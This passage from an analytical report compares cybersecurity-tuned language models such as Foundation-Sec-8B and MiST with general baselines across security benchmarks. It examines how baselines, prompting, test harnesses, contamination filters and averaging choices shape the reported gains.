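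Both gains are larger than chance would explain. On the 2,500 multiple-choice questions, the 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 64% for Llama and 64% to 68% for Foundation-Sec-8B. On the 1,000 root-cause questions, they are 60% to 66% and 69% to 75%, respectively. The loss on SecBench could be due to chance, because that test has only about 600 questions. The loss on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, is probably real.

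The choice of worked examples also affected the baseline. Llama's root-cause score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the ten runs, so a team that ran it once could easily have got 60% or 66%. The same trained model would have gained 12 points over the first score or 6 over the second.

The gains appeared only on CTIBench. Foundation-Sec-8B may have learned more about threat intelligence, as Cisco intended. It may also have been trained on some of the answers. Public vulnerability databases often list the weakness type next to the description, so a corpus with vulnerability records in it could contain the solutions to root-cause questions. Kassianik and colleagues describe removing duplicates and personal data from the corpus, but mention no filter for benchmark material. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), whose paper *MiST* covers a later security model, removed from their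 source data every vulnerability record that appears in the root-cause test.

Cisco's team also compared Foundation-Sec-8B with Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The two did about equally well on CTIBench, where Foundation-Sec-8B scored 1.6 points lower on multiple choice and 1.1 points higher on root-cause mapping. But it was 7 points behind on CyberMetric and 11 behind on SecBench, which test security knowledge more generally.

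### The instruction-tuned version

For the August release, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline. The team again ran each security test ten times at temperature 0.3, but the prompt contained only a short instruction and the question, with no worked examples. Chat models often respond to examples by adding phrases such as "Sure, here's the answer", which a parser can misread.

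The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an untuned Alibaba model tested under the same conditions. The table gives severity prediction as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Gain in points | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 55.8% | 69.2% | +13.4 | 57.2% |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 61.7% | 64.4% | +2.7 | 64.4% |
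| CTIBench severity prediction | 81.5% | 80.2% | −1.3 | 80.4% |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.7% | 83.0% | −1.7 | 85.9% |
| SecBench, English questions | 72.3% | 68.5% | −3.8 | 76.7% |
| SecEval | 85.5% | 83.3% | −2.2 | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.9% | 60.2% | −7.7 | 71.7% |

The security model scored below its baseline on four of the six security tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no special security training, tied with or beat the security model on five.

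The large gain on root-cause mapping is partly due to a low baseline. Llama's base checkpoint scored 63.0% with five examples, while the instruction-tuned Llama scored 55.8% with none. Measured from 63.0%, the gain of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct would be 6.2 points instead of 13.4. Base checkpoints usually gave the lower baseline in the previous section, but here the base checkpoint gave the higher one, probably because the examples showed it the form of the answer and how specific the CWE entry should be.

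The baseline fell again in the third report. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, the reasoning version scored 75.3% on root-cause mapping, 22.2 points above the instruction-tuned Llama, which implies a baseline of 53.1%. The gain over the base checkpoint's 63.0% would be 12.3 points. All three comparisons are correct for the baselines they use, but a reader who sees gains of 9, 13 and 22 points could think that Cisco's training improved much faster than it did. The score rose by 3.3 points between the first version and the reasoning version.

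The instruction-tuned version of Foundation-Sec-8B lost more general knowledge than the first version. On MMLU, the first version scored 2.4 points lower than Llama, and the instruction-tuned version scored 7.7 points lower than Llama's instruction-tuned version. Most of that gap seems to come from instruction training, since Llama's score rose 6 points after Meta's training and Foundation-Sec's rose less than 1 point after Cisco's. The change of prompt may account for part of this. Compared with Llama's instruction-tuned version, Foundation-Sec's also scored 4.8 points lower on a general reasoning test and about 2 points lower on mathematics and programming. It scored 2 points higher on a test of following instructions, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well people would like a chatbot's answers, was 35%, compared with 24% for Llama's.

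Weerawardhena and colleagues checked public instruction datasets for contamination, but not Cisco's pretraining text. For the dataset Primus-Reasoning, their four matching methods flagged between 75% and 92% of the root-cause questions, which is unsurprising because its developers built it from CTIBench. One method, which compares the meaning of texts, also matched 28% of CyberMetric questions to Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, but only 0.6% remained after a language model checked these matches. Security texts share so much vocabulary that this method can flag leaks where there are none.

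### Three later tests

Three groups have since compared their own models, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen3, with Foundation-Sec-8B. *RedSage* (2026) presents an 8B model and follows Cisco's prompting pattern, with five worked examples for base checkpoints and none for instruction-tuned models. The other two groups are IBM, which developed CyberPal 2.0, and the MiST team.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of models from 4B to 20B. The 20B model started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the smaller ones from Qwen3. The training data came from SecKnowledge, the same team's earlier collection of about 403,000 security instructions and answers. A larger model rewrote the short answers as step-by-step explanations, using formats that security experts had edited and evidence from web searches. On nine security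 tests, the 8B version averaged 80.4%, compared with 65.9% for the untuned Qwen3-8B.

That gain of 14.4 points depends on which checkpoint training started from. The team started from Qwen3's base checkpoint but used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B as its baseline. It also ran the same training from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and compared the results on three of the tests. The average gain was 15.2 points from the base checkpoint and 5.6 from the instruction-tuned one.

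The gain also varied with the kind of test. It was 27.0 points on a test from the same team in which models judge whether two entries in security catalogues are related. The training data include many such relationships. The gain on CyberMetric was 1.4 points. On a new task, matching unseen threat reports to attack techniques, the 8B model's score rose from 74.0% to 78.3%.

Levi and colleagues tested Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct as a competitor. They told each model to reason before answering, gave no worked examples and set the temperature to zero. Ovadia and colleagues also used the instruction-tuned version, as their list of model files shows, although their results table calls it "Foundation-Sec-8B". They ran each test five times at a temperature of 0.3 and turned off the separate reasoning mode in models that had one.

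| Tested by | Version | Worked examples | CTIBench multiple choice | CTIBench root-cause mapping | SecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Base | Five | 66.2% | 72.0% | not used |
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | None | 64.4% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Levi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | None | 63.2% | 68.0% | 54.8% |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | One for SecEval only | 58.2% | 67.9% | 65.0% |

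The root-cause scores for the instruction-tuned version agree to within 1.3 points. The expected answer is "CWE" followed by a number, which a program can easily find even in a long explanation. Some of the agreement is probably coincidence, because the groups used different sets of questions. Levi and colleagues counted 1,995 root-cause questions under application security alone, while the MiST version of the test has 1,000 in total.

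The multiple-choice scores differ more. The harness is the likely cause, because two other security models also scored lower in the MiST tests:

| CTIBench multiple choice | Weerawardhena and colleagues | Levi and colleagues | Ovadia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 64.4% | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Primus-merged 8B | 64.3% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
| DeepHat 7B | 64.5% | 61.2% | 54.7% |

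The three models were practically tied in Cisco's tests. Primus came first in IBM's tests and Foundation-Sec came first by 3.5 points in the MiST tests, so a buyer's choice would depend on which results they read.

Two details of the MiST harness could have lowered the scores. The prompt asked for a last line containing only the answer's letter, but Ovadia and colleagues describe a program that takes the first valid letter in the response. If it worked that way on this test, a model that discussed option A before correctly choosing C would have got the question wrong. The harness also used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse earlier words and can disrupt answers that must follow a fixed format. The paper doesn't test the effect of either detail.

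### SecEval with one answer or several

Scores differed most on SecEval, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documentation. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored 83.3% in Cisco's test, 65.0% in the MiST test and 54.8% in IBM's. DeepHat's scores varied even more, at 88.0%, 62.4% and 33.2% in the same three tests.

Some SecEval questions have more than one correct option, as Levi and colleagues note, and Ovadia and colleagues scored the benchmark as a multi-select test of 2,189 questions. Cisco prompted for a single letter and parsed the output for one, so its high scores probably come from single-answer questions only. In the earlier report, Kassianik and colleagues put the English section at a little over 1,200 questions, which would be consistent with Cisco using a subset.

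Multi-select questions are much harder to guess because four options allow 15 non-empty answers, which lowers the chance level from 25% to about 7%. The model also has to write several letters in a format the parser accepts. The MiST prompt included a worked example of this and IBM's did not, which may explain some of DeepHat's drop from 62% to 33%.

Kassianik and colleagues had left SecEval out of the first report because they considered it saturated. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% and GPT-4 scored 90%, too close to show much difference between them. Multi-select scoring removes this ceiling effect. In the MiST table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.7%, so there was still room for scores above those of the small models.

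Comparing scores from different tables can make a gain look like a loss. On CTIBench multiple choice, Cisco measured the instruction-tuned Llama at 61.7%, and the MiST team measured Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct at 58.2%. Those two scores suggest that security training lowered the score by 3.5 points, but Cisco's own comparison shows a gain of 2.7. The main comparisons by Levi and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues leave out Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't tell from them how much Foundation-Sec-8B gained under their conditions.

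### The ageing baseline

A security model's published gain over its starting model remains correct, but it is little help in choosing a model, because other developers keep releasing better untuned models of the same size. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025. A security model built on Llama 3.1 has to make up the difference in ability between the two before it is any better than an untuned Qwen3.

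The three later groups all tested Qwen3-8B as well. Their averages cover different sets of tests, so the scores can be compared only within a row.

| Average over security tests | Foundation-Sec-8B | Untuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| *RedSage*, base checkpoints | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| *RedSage*, instruction-tuned | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Levi and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Ovadia and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 53.5% | 48.6% |

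In three of the four comparisons, the untuned model matches or beats the security model. On SecEval in the MiST table, Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% and Foundation-Sec-8B 65.0%. With 2,189 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so this is best read as a tie. That is a poor result after training on 5.1 billion tokens of security text if the aim was to have the best small model for that test.

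Defenders of the specialised model can point to the last row, where it leads by 4.9 points. The lead comes from four of the thirteen tests, all on threat intelligence:

| Test in the MiST comparison | Foundation-Sec-8B | Qwen3-8B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique extraction | 37.3% | 9.4% | +27.9 |
| Root-cause mapping | 67.9% | 53.5% | +14.4 |
| Choice of mitigations | 18.7% | 5.5% | +13.2 |
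| Threat-actor attribution | 26.4% | 15.0% | +11.4 |

On the other nine tests, Qwen3-8B leads by half a point on average. Three of the four tasks come from AthenaBench, which *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes as an extension of CTIBench that draws new questions from live sources. The attribution test has only 100 questions, so that difference is uncertain, but the 28-point difference on 500 technique-extraction questions is too large to be chance.

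The lead also fits the training data, since Cisco gave extra weight to text on attackers' techniques. The gains in the Reasoning-8B report imply that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct also beat the instruction-tuned Llama by 22.6 points on CTIBench's own technique-extraction task. Continued pretraining on security text seems to have taught the model useful facts about attackers, and a newer general model had not matched it in this area.

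Foundation-Sec-8B's lead over Qwen3 depends on how the evaluator runs that model. Ovadia and colleagues turned Qwen3's reasoning mode off and found Foundation-Sec-8B 14.4 points ahead on root-cause mapping. Levi and colleagues left it on and found a lead of 4.7 points. The two groups used different sets of questions, so the reasoning mode may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning takes more time and computing power per answer, so a team that processes thousands of vulnerability records a day may prefer to leave it off.

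These test results therefore give a security team reason to try Foundation-Sec-8B for sorting vulnerabilities or extracting attack techniques, but little reason to choose it over an untuned Qwen3-8B for general security questions. Qwen3-8B will also become an outdated baseline as newer small models appear. To find out how a specialised model compares, a team has to rerun it, its starting model and the best current untuned model in the same test harness.

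## MiST and Qwen3-8B on thirteen measures

Untuned Qwen3-8B matched or beat Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's security model, in most of the comparisons above. Ovadia and colleagues at the company Dream trained a security model called MiST from the same Qwen family. In a paper for EMNLP 2026, a language processing conference, they report that Qwen3-8B averaged 48.6% over thirteen security tests and the 8B version of MiST averaged 62.4%, a gain of 13.8 points.

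Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST in three stages. First, they collected about 220,000 security documents, such as vulnerability records, standards, vendor manuals and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. A larger Qwen model rewrote these as textbook chapters, paraphrases, short questions with written answers, and explanations of severity scores and weakness types. This produced almost a billion tokens, about a fifth as many as Cisco used. They call this stage mid-training because it falls between a model's original training and its instruction training. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, with just under a quarter of the text about security. The model scored 62.4% after this stage. The third stage used general data to train the model to prefer the better of two answers, and the average fell to 61.7%.

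### The six benchmarks

The thirteen scores come from six benchmarks. CTIBench, the threat-intelligence benchmark from the previous section, supplies two of them, multiple choice and root-cause mapping.

Three of the thirteen measures come from *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. GPT-4o wrote two sets of four-option questions, one about attack techniques and one about software weaknesses, and human annotators discarded the faulty ones. In the third test, the model reads a vulnerability record and decides whether a statement about it is true, so guessing would score 50%. The facts are in the prompt, so this test measures reading more than memory.

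AthenaBench supplies four. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, had GPT-5 write 3,000 knowledge questions with five options each, so the chance level is 20%. The other three tasks have no options to choose from. For technique extraction, GPT-5 turned ATT&CK's description of a technique into a short account of an attack, and the model has to name the technique. An invented example:

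> An intruder on a payroll server packs the staff records into a password-protected archive before copying them out. Which ATT&CK technique is this?

The expected answer would be T1560 (archive collected data). A model that answered T1074 (data staged) would get no credit, although intruders often do both.

Choosing mitigations starts from similar accounts, but the model has to list the defences that ATT&CK links to the technique. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct answers that the model found):

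F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If ATT&CK lists four defences and the model names two, one of them correct, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. In the fourth task, threat-actor attribution, the model has to name a hacking group from anonymous bullet points. GPT-5 wrote these from public reports about the groups, and human reviewers checked them for leftover clues.

PrimeVul tests whether a model can recognise vulnerable code. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, collected C and C++ functions from open-source projects and paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each version separately, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that gives nearly every function the same answer scores poorly. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2, a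 7B code model, reached 97% accuracy on the full test set because almost all the functions in it are safe, but it got only 2.3% of the pairs right. Ovadia and colleagues tested models on 435 pairs, asking once for a plain yes or no and once for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Each version of the test counts as one of the thirteen measures.

SecEval and the computer-security part of MMLU supply one score each. The MMLU part has only 100 questions. SecEval has 2,189, of which 927 have more than one correct option, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks. A model gets credit only for the exact set of letters. In the audit, eight models answered with a single letter on 10% to 33% of the questions with several correct options, partly because the wording of some questions suggests that only one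 option is right.

### Scores before and after

The table lists the tests from the lowest baseline score to the highest. The last column gives the gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is 100 minus Qwen3-8B's score.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MiST 8B | Gain in points | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul pairs, plain answer | 2.0 | 14.0 | +12.0 | 12% |
| AthenaBench mitigations (F1) | 5.5 | 29.4 | +23.9 | 25% |
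| AthenaBench technique extraction | 9.4 | 60.2 | +50.8 | 56% |
| PrimeVul pairs, step-by-step | 13.0 | 18.0 | +5.0 | 6% |
| AthenaBench attribution | 15.0 | 23.8 | +8.8 | 10% |
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 53.5 | 74.1 | +20.6 | 44% |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 58.2 | 78.9 | +20.7 | 50% |
| SecEval | 66.7 | 72.2 | +5.5 | 17% |
| AthenaBench knowledge questions | 75.2 | 86.0 | +10.8 | 44% |
| MMLU computer security | 78.0 | 82.8 | +4.8 | 22% |
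| SECURE attack techniques | 83.8 | 93.7 | +9.9 | 61% |
| SECURE vulnerability statements | 84.5 | 85.4 | +0.9 | 6% |
| SECURE weaknesses | 87.5 | 92.7 | +5.2 | 42% |

The gains total 178.9 points, an average of 13.8 across the thirteen tests. Technique extraction accounts for 50.8 of those points, or 28%. The average gain on the other twelve tests is 10.7 points.

Qwen3-8B averaged 48.6% across the thirteen tests, but it scored 15% or less on five and more than 53% on the other eight. MiST scored an average of 20.1 points higher on the five low tests and 9.8 points higher on the eight high ones, partly because the high ones left less room for improvement. On the three SECURE tests, no model could have gained more than about 16 points. MiST gained 61% of the available points on SECURE's attack-technique questions, a larger share than on technique extraction, but this added only 9.9 points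 to the total.

The remaining room for improvement may be smaller than it looks, because answer keys contain mistakes. Berriche and colleagues used an automated search of official sources to check 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and confirmed errors in 238 (24%). The overall error rate is far lower, because these were suspicious questions picked from a much larger set.

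On the two smallest tests, the gain could be due to chance. A score of 78% on MMLU's 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 85%, which includes MiST's 82.8%. For attribution, also with 100 questions, the intervals overlap, at 9% to 23% before training and 17% to 33% after. Ovadia and colleagues ran every test five times, but always on the same questions, so the repeats don't show how the models would do on other questions.

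### Below chance on PrimeVul

PrimeVul has a floor effect of an unusual kind, because a model that knows nothing can score almost anything from 0% to 25%. Suppose a model calls any function vulnerable with probability q, whatever the code. It gets a pair right when it says "vulnerable" to the first version and "safe" to the second, so its expected score is

q(1 − q)

A guesser who flips a coin (q = 0.5) scores 25%. One who says "vulnerable" 2% or 98% of the time scores about 2%, the same as untuned Qwen3-8B, and one who says it 17% of the time scores 14%, the same as MiST. MiST's gain on the plain question could therefore come from a change in how often it answers "vulnerable", without any better understanding of code.

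The share of reversed pairs, where a model gets both answers wrong, would help to settle this. Guessing produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones, so a model with real skill should have many more correct pairs than reversed ones. Ding and colleagues report both shares, and StarCoder2 got 2.3% of pairs correct and 1.2% reversed. The MiST tables give only the share of correct pairs.

Models without this training can also match MiST's best PrimeVul score, 18%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports scores of 7% to 18% for a group of models on PrimeVul's pairs, including 17% for an 8B model. The best untuned result it reports on any public set of such pairs is about 22%. A pipeline of several agents reached 64%, so the task is possible, but that system first writes out what the code is supposed to do.

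### Other ways to average

An unweighted average treats each score as equally important. Attribution, with 100 questions, counts as much as CTIBench's 2,500 multiple-choice questions. AthenaBench counts four times and SecEval once, and the same PrimeVul pairs count twice. Different weights change the size of the gain:

| Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Thirteen scores weighted equally (as published) | 13.8 |
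| Weighted by number of questions or pairs | 13.5 |
| Six benchmarks weighted equally | 11.4 |
| Twelve scores, without technique extraction | 10.7 |
| Median of the thirteen gains | 9.9 |

The model improved by every method, so the choice of method matters little for judging whether training helped, but it matters more when comparing two models with similar scores. MiST 8B averages 1.2 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (61.2%), which also ran without its reasoning mode. Most of that lead comes from PrimeVul, where both models scored below chance. Without the two PrimeVul scores, MiST averages 70.8% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 70.7%.

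Including more tests in an average may also add less evidence than it seems to. Berriche and colleagues compared ten models on 23 tasks, including nearly all the tests here except PrimeVul, and found that a single statistical component explained 95% of the variation in scores. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. However, they standardised the scores within each model, so this component may partly reflect some tasks being harder than others for every model. MiST's uneven gains suggest that security training can raise some of these scores far more than others.

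### Which Qwen3-8B to compare with

Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST from the base checkpoint, Qwen3-8B-Base, but the 48.6% belongs to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The published gain therefore compares two finished models and does not measure one model before and after training. Two control runs help to separate the effects:

| Model | Average | Difference from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, no further training | 48.6% | – |
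| Base checkpoint, supervised fine-tuning only | 57.6% | +9.0 |
| Base checkpoint, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | +13.8 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, same two stages | 60.6% | +12.0 |

The last row compares the same model before and after training, so 12.0 points is the gain as this report defines it. The starting checkpoint accounts for only 1.8 points of the published figure, but it mattered far more for IBM's CyberPal models.

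The second row shows that nearly two thirds of the gain occurred without mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised technique extraction from 9.4% to 44.5%, and mid-training added the remaining 15.7 points. The fine-tuning data included about 308,000 security conversations, which a model had generated from the same documents used in mid-training, including ATT&CK. The controls don't include a run with only the general conversations, which would have shown how much of the 9.0 points came from security material and how much from a different style of instruction training.

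Mid-training accounted for almost all of the gain on PrimeVul's plain question, raising the score from 2.9% to 14.0%. On SECURE's vulnerability statements, the model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 7.9 points below instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, and mid-training added 8.8 points, for a small net gain.

None of these runs gives the score of the base checkpoint before any training. As a rough substitute, *RedSage* reports scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on seven of the same tests. On the multiple-choice tests, it records the option the model gave the highest probability.

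| Test | Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, in the MiST tests | Qwen3-8B-Base with five examples, in the *RedSage* tests | MiST 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench multiple choice | 58.2 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 53.5 | 63.5 | 74.1 |
| SECURE attack techniques | 83.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| SECURE weaknesses | 87.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| SECURE vulnerability statements | 84.5 | 75.1 | 85.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
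| SecEval | 66.7 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| Average | 73.2 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

On these seven tests, MiST gained 9.7 points over the instruction-tuned model but only 3.9 over the base checkpoint it started from, and on four of them it did no better than the checkpoint. The 3.9 is a rough figure because the harnesses differ and picking the most probable option is the more lenient method. SecEval is the least comparable row because comparing single options suits questions with one correct answer. But *RedSage* reported an average of 74.2% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on the seven tests, close to the 73.2% in the MiST tests. The difference between the two Qwen columns is therefore more likely to come from the checkpoint, the examples and the scoring method than from a general difference between the two laboratories.

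The base checkpoint apparently already contained much of the knowledge behind the SECURE scores. Alibaba's instruction training, or the lack of examples in the prompt, made that knowledge harder to elicit. The CTIBench gains persist after the change of baseline, at about 10 points each.

Alam and colleagues' own tests of Qwen3-8B support the AthenaBench baselines. They got 75.7% on the knowledge questions, 11.8% on technique extraction, 5.5% on mitigations and 16.0% on attribution, all within 2.4 points of the MiST team's figures. Both groups used the benchmark's own prompts, so a different prompt might still raise the scores. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, switching between a plain prompt, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning changed technique extraction scores by up to 40 points.

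The MiST team turned off the reasoning mode, which keeps the conditions equal and reduces computation but removes a feature available to anyone who downloads Qwen3-8B. The PrimeVul results give a hint of the effect, because one of the benchmark's two prompts asks for reasoning in the answer itself. This prompt raised untuned Qwen3-8B's score from 2.0% to 13.0%. MiST's training added 12.0 points with the plain prompt but only 5.0 with the reasoning prompt. None of the other measures includes such a pair of prompts, so the size of MiST's gain over Qwen3-8B with reasoning on is unknown.

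### Raw text and general ability

Ovadia and colleagues also tested training on the documents without rewriting them, which is how Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B. They combined their documents with Primus, a public collection of security text, and trained the base checkpoint on about 2.4 billion tokens, then applied the same supervised fine-tuning. This model did better than Qwen3-8B but worse than MiST on nearly all the tests, although its first stage used more than twice as much text as MiST's.

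The comparison changes both the source documents and the rewriting, since most of the raw text came from Primus and most of MiST's text came from the selected documents. It therefore supports the whole recipe over raw text but doesn't show whether the selection or the rewriting helped more. In further runs, leaving out any one of the four kinds of rewriting lowered the average by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Without the explanations of severity scores and weakness types, root-cause mapping fell from 74.1% to 65.8%, slightly below the model with no mid-training. A link between this kind of training text and the task it resembles is plausible. The smaller differences are less certain, because each comes from a single training run.

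Unlike Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, MiST shows no large loss of ability on four general tests:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MiST 8B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.1 | 86.0 | +8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.7 | 88.9 | −0.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.4 | 74.5 | +1.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.0 | 88.4 | −1.6 |

The average rose by about 2 points, all of it from ARC-Challenge. The average on the other three tests fell by 0.4, which could be chance. About half of the text in the first two stages was general instruction data, which probably protected these abilities. The result also depends on the baseline. In the *RedSage* tests, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.7% on MMLU and the instruction-tuned version scored 73.6%, so MiST may have lost some general knowledge compared with its own starting checkpoint.

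### Keeping test questions out of the training data

To limit contamination, Ovadia and colleagues took three precautions, each at a different point in the preparation of the data.

Before any rewriting, they removed from the source documents every vulnerability record that appears in CTIBench's root-cause or severity tests. They also removed code records whose fix appears in PrimeVul's validation or test set, matching them by commit hash, a unique code for each change to a project's files. Matching by identifier makes this step dependable, and removing a record before rewriting prevents the rewriting model from producing ten paraphrases of it. But the listed removals cover only CTIBench's vulnerability tasks and PrimeVul. Removing ATT&CK's techniques in the same way would make it impossible to teach a model about ATT&CK.

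Another precaution was to keep the multiple-choice format out of all the rewritten security text. Models can learn clues from the format, and earlier research had found that some could reproduce the missing wrong options of MMLU questions word for word. MiST's gains on multiple-choice tests are therefore unlikely to come from practice with security quizzes, unlike the gains of models trained on one part of CyberMetric and tested on another. This precaution does not cover the general instruction data, which Ovadia and colleagues took from a public collection.

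The last precaution was a filter on the finished training data for all three stages. It works as follows:

1. Collect the questions, reference answers and task instructions of all the benchmarks, which gave 27,201 pieces of text.
2. Convert everything to lower case and strip out punctuation.
3. List every run of 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram). This gave about 467,000 different ones.
4. Do the same with each training sample, and delete the whole sample if even one of its 13-grams is on the list.

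The filter deleted about 3.78% of the samples for the first two stages, or roughly 130,000 of 3.5 million. That number doesn't measure how much of the test had leaked, because the list includes the standard instructions in the prompts, and a catalogue's official wording can appear in both the test and the training samples without a leak. Most of the deleted samples came from rewritten ATT&CK and vulnerability records.

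The filter misses paraphrases. A 20-word sentence contains eight 13-grams, and the tenth word is in all of them, so replacing that word hides the sentence from the filter. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased, reformatted or equivalent test content may remain, and they recommend testing on private questions and on material newer than the training data.

This weakness matters most for technique extraction, the test with the largest gain. GPT-5 made its questions by rewriting ATT&CK's descriptions of techniques, and MiST's training data contain another model's rewritings of the same catalogue. The test and training text can therefore describe the same technique in different words, and a word filter would miss the overlap. Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the test should measure. Learning the catalogue makes an analyst or a model better at the job, but the overlap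 makes the result weaker evidence that MiST can handle an attack report that doesn't follow the catalogue's description. CyberPal improved only a little when IBM tested it on unseen reports.

A search tool could supply some of the same knowledge. When Alam and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its score rose from 32.6% to 51.9% on mitigations and from 39% to 63% on attribution. On technique extraction it rose only from 76.0% to 79.6%.

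A filter that compares meaning could catch some of the paraphrases. *RedSage* deleted every generated training question whose similarity in meaning to a question in its own benchmark was above 0.9, where 1 means the same. This removed only 0.31% of its training data. The weakness of this method is false alarms, as Cisco's check of public data showed, so the two filters would work better together than either does alone.

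### Training further from a higher start

Ovadia and colleagues then asked whether MiST was also a better model to train further. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and the final, preference-trained version of MiST on PrimeVul's training functions with the same procedure, and tested both on the held-out pairs.

| Starting model | Prompt | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain answer | 2.2 | 2.8 | +0.6 |
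| Qwen3-8B | Step-by-step | 13.6 | 13.5 | −0.1 |
| MiST 8B | Plain answer | 10.3 | 16.3 | +6.0 |
| MiST 8B | Step-by-step | 15.2 | 19.2 | +4.0 |

The stronger starting model gained more. The 32B versions showed the same pattern, with MiST gaining 7.8 points on the plain question and Qwen 0.5. But all the 8B scores remain below the 25% expected from coin flips, and fine-tuning may have changed both how often MiST outputs "vulnerable" and how well it reads code.

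The team also used reinforcement learning on three tasks: naming the weakness type from a vulnerability's description, predicting the vulnerability's severity properties, and naming the weakness type from code. MiST was more accurate than Qwen3-8B at every checkpoint during training, and its answer probabilities changed less from their starting values. This is weaker evidence than the PrimeVul result, because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead without learning any faster.

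MiST probably had the advantage because it had already seen similar material. Its mid-training text explained weakness types and severity scores, and its source documents included vulnerable code alongside the repaired versions. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model getting some answers right by itself, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends partly on the starting model. Training on PrimeVul added about six points for MiST but less than one for Qwen3-8B, so a team that read only the MiST rows of the table might overestimate the gain for Qwen3-8B.

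## Finding known flaws in source code with very small models

PrimeVul tests whether a model can tell if a single function is vulnerable. In practice, someone first has to find that function among thousands of files, and a test can either leave this step to the model or do it in advance. In 2026, Cisco gave its Antares models, the smallest of which has 350 million parameters, a whole project to search. The same year, Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, showed small open models only the code that contained the flaw. The smallest untrained model scored 0.001 out of 1 on Cisco's test, while all eight models in Fort's test found the main flaw.

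### The Antares task

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, all built from IBM's Granite 4.0. The team first fine-tuned them on example texts, of which about 72% were security reasoning and 15% were records of a model searching through code with terminal commands. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models mainly for naming the right files.

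Cisco's Vulnerability Localization Benchmark has 500 tasks from 290 real software projects. In each task, the model gets a general description of a CWE weakness type and a copy of a project that contains a flaw of that type. An invented example:

> CWE-22: the software builds a file path from outside input without keeping the path inside the intended folder. Which files in this project contain the flaw?

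The model can issue up to 15 commands that list, search or read files. It then submits a list of files or declares that it found no flaw. It never sees the security advisory, but the type of flaw is a substantial hint, as is the fact that every project contains one.

According to a copy of the Antares-1B model card at FriendliAI, the answer key is the set of files that the developers changed in the real fix, excluding tests, documentation and configuration. This key is practical but imperfect, since a fix can also change files that were not flawed.

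The score is F1, as in AthenaBench's mitigation task. For lists of files it simplifies to

F1 = 2h / (s + t)

where h is the number of correct files submitted, s the number of files submitted and t the number in the answer key. In one of the tasks, the key held two files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted two, one of them correct, so its F1 was 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Antares-3B submitted both correct files and scored 1.

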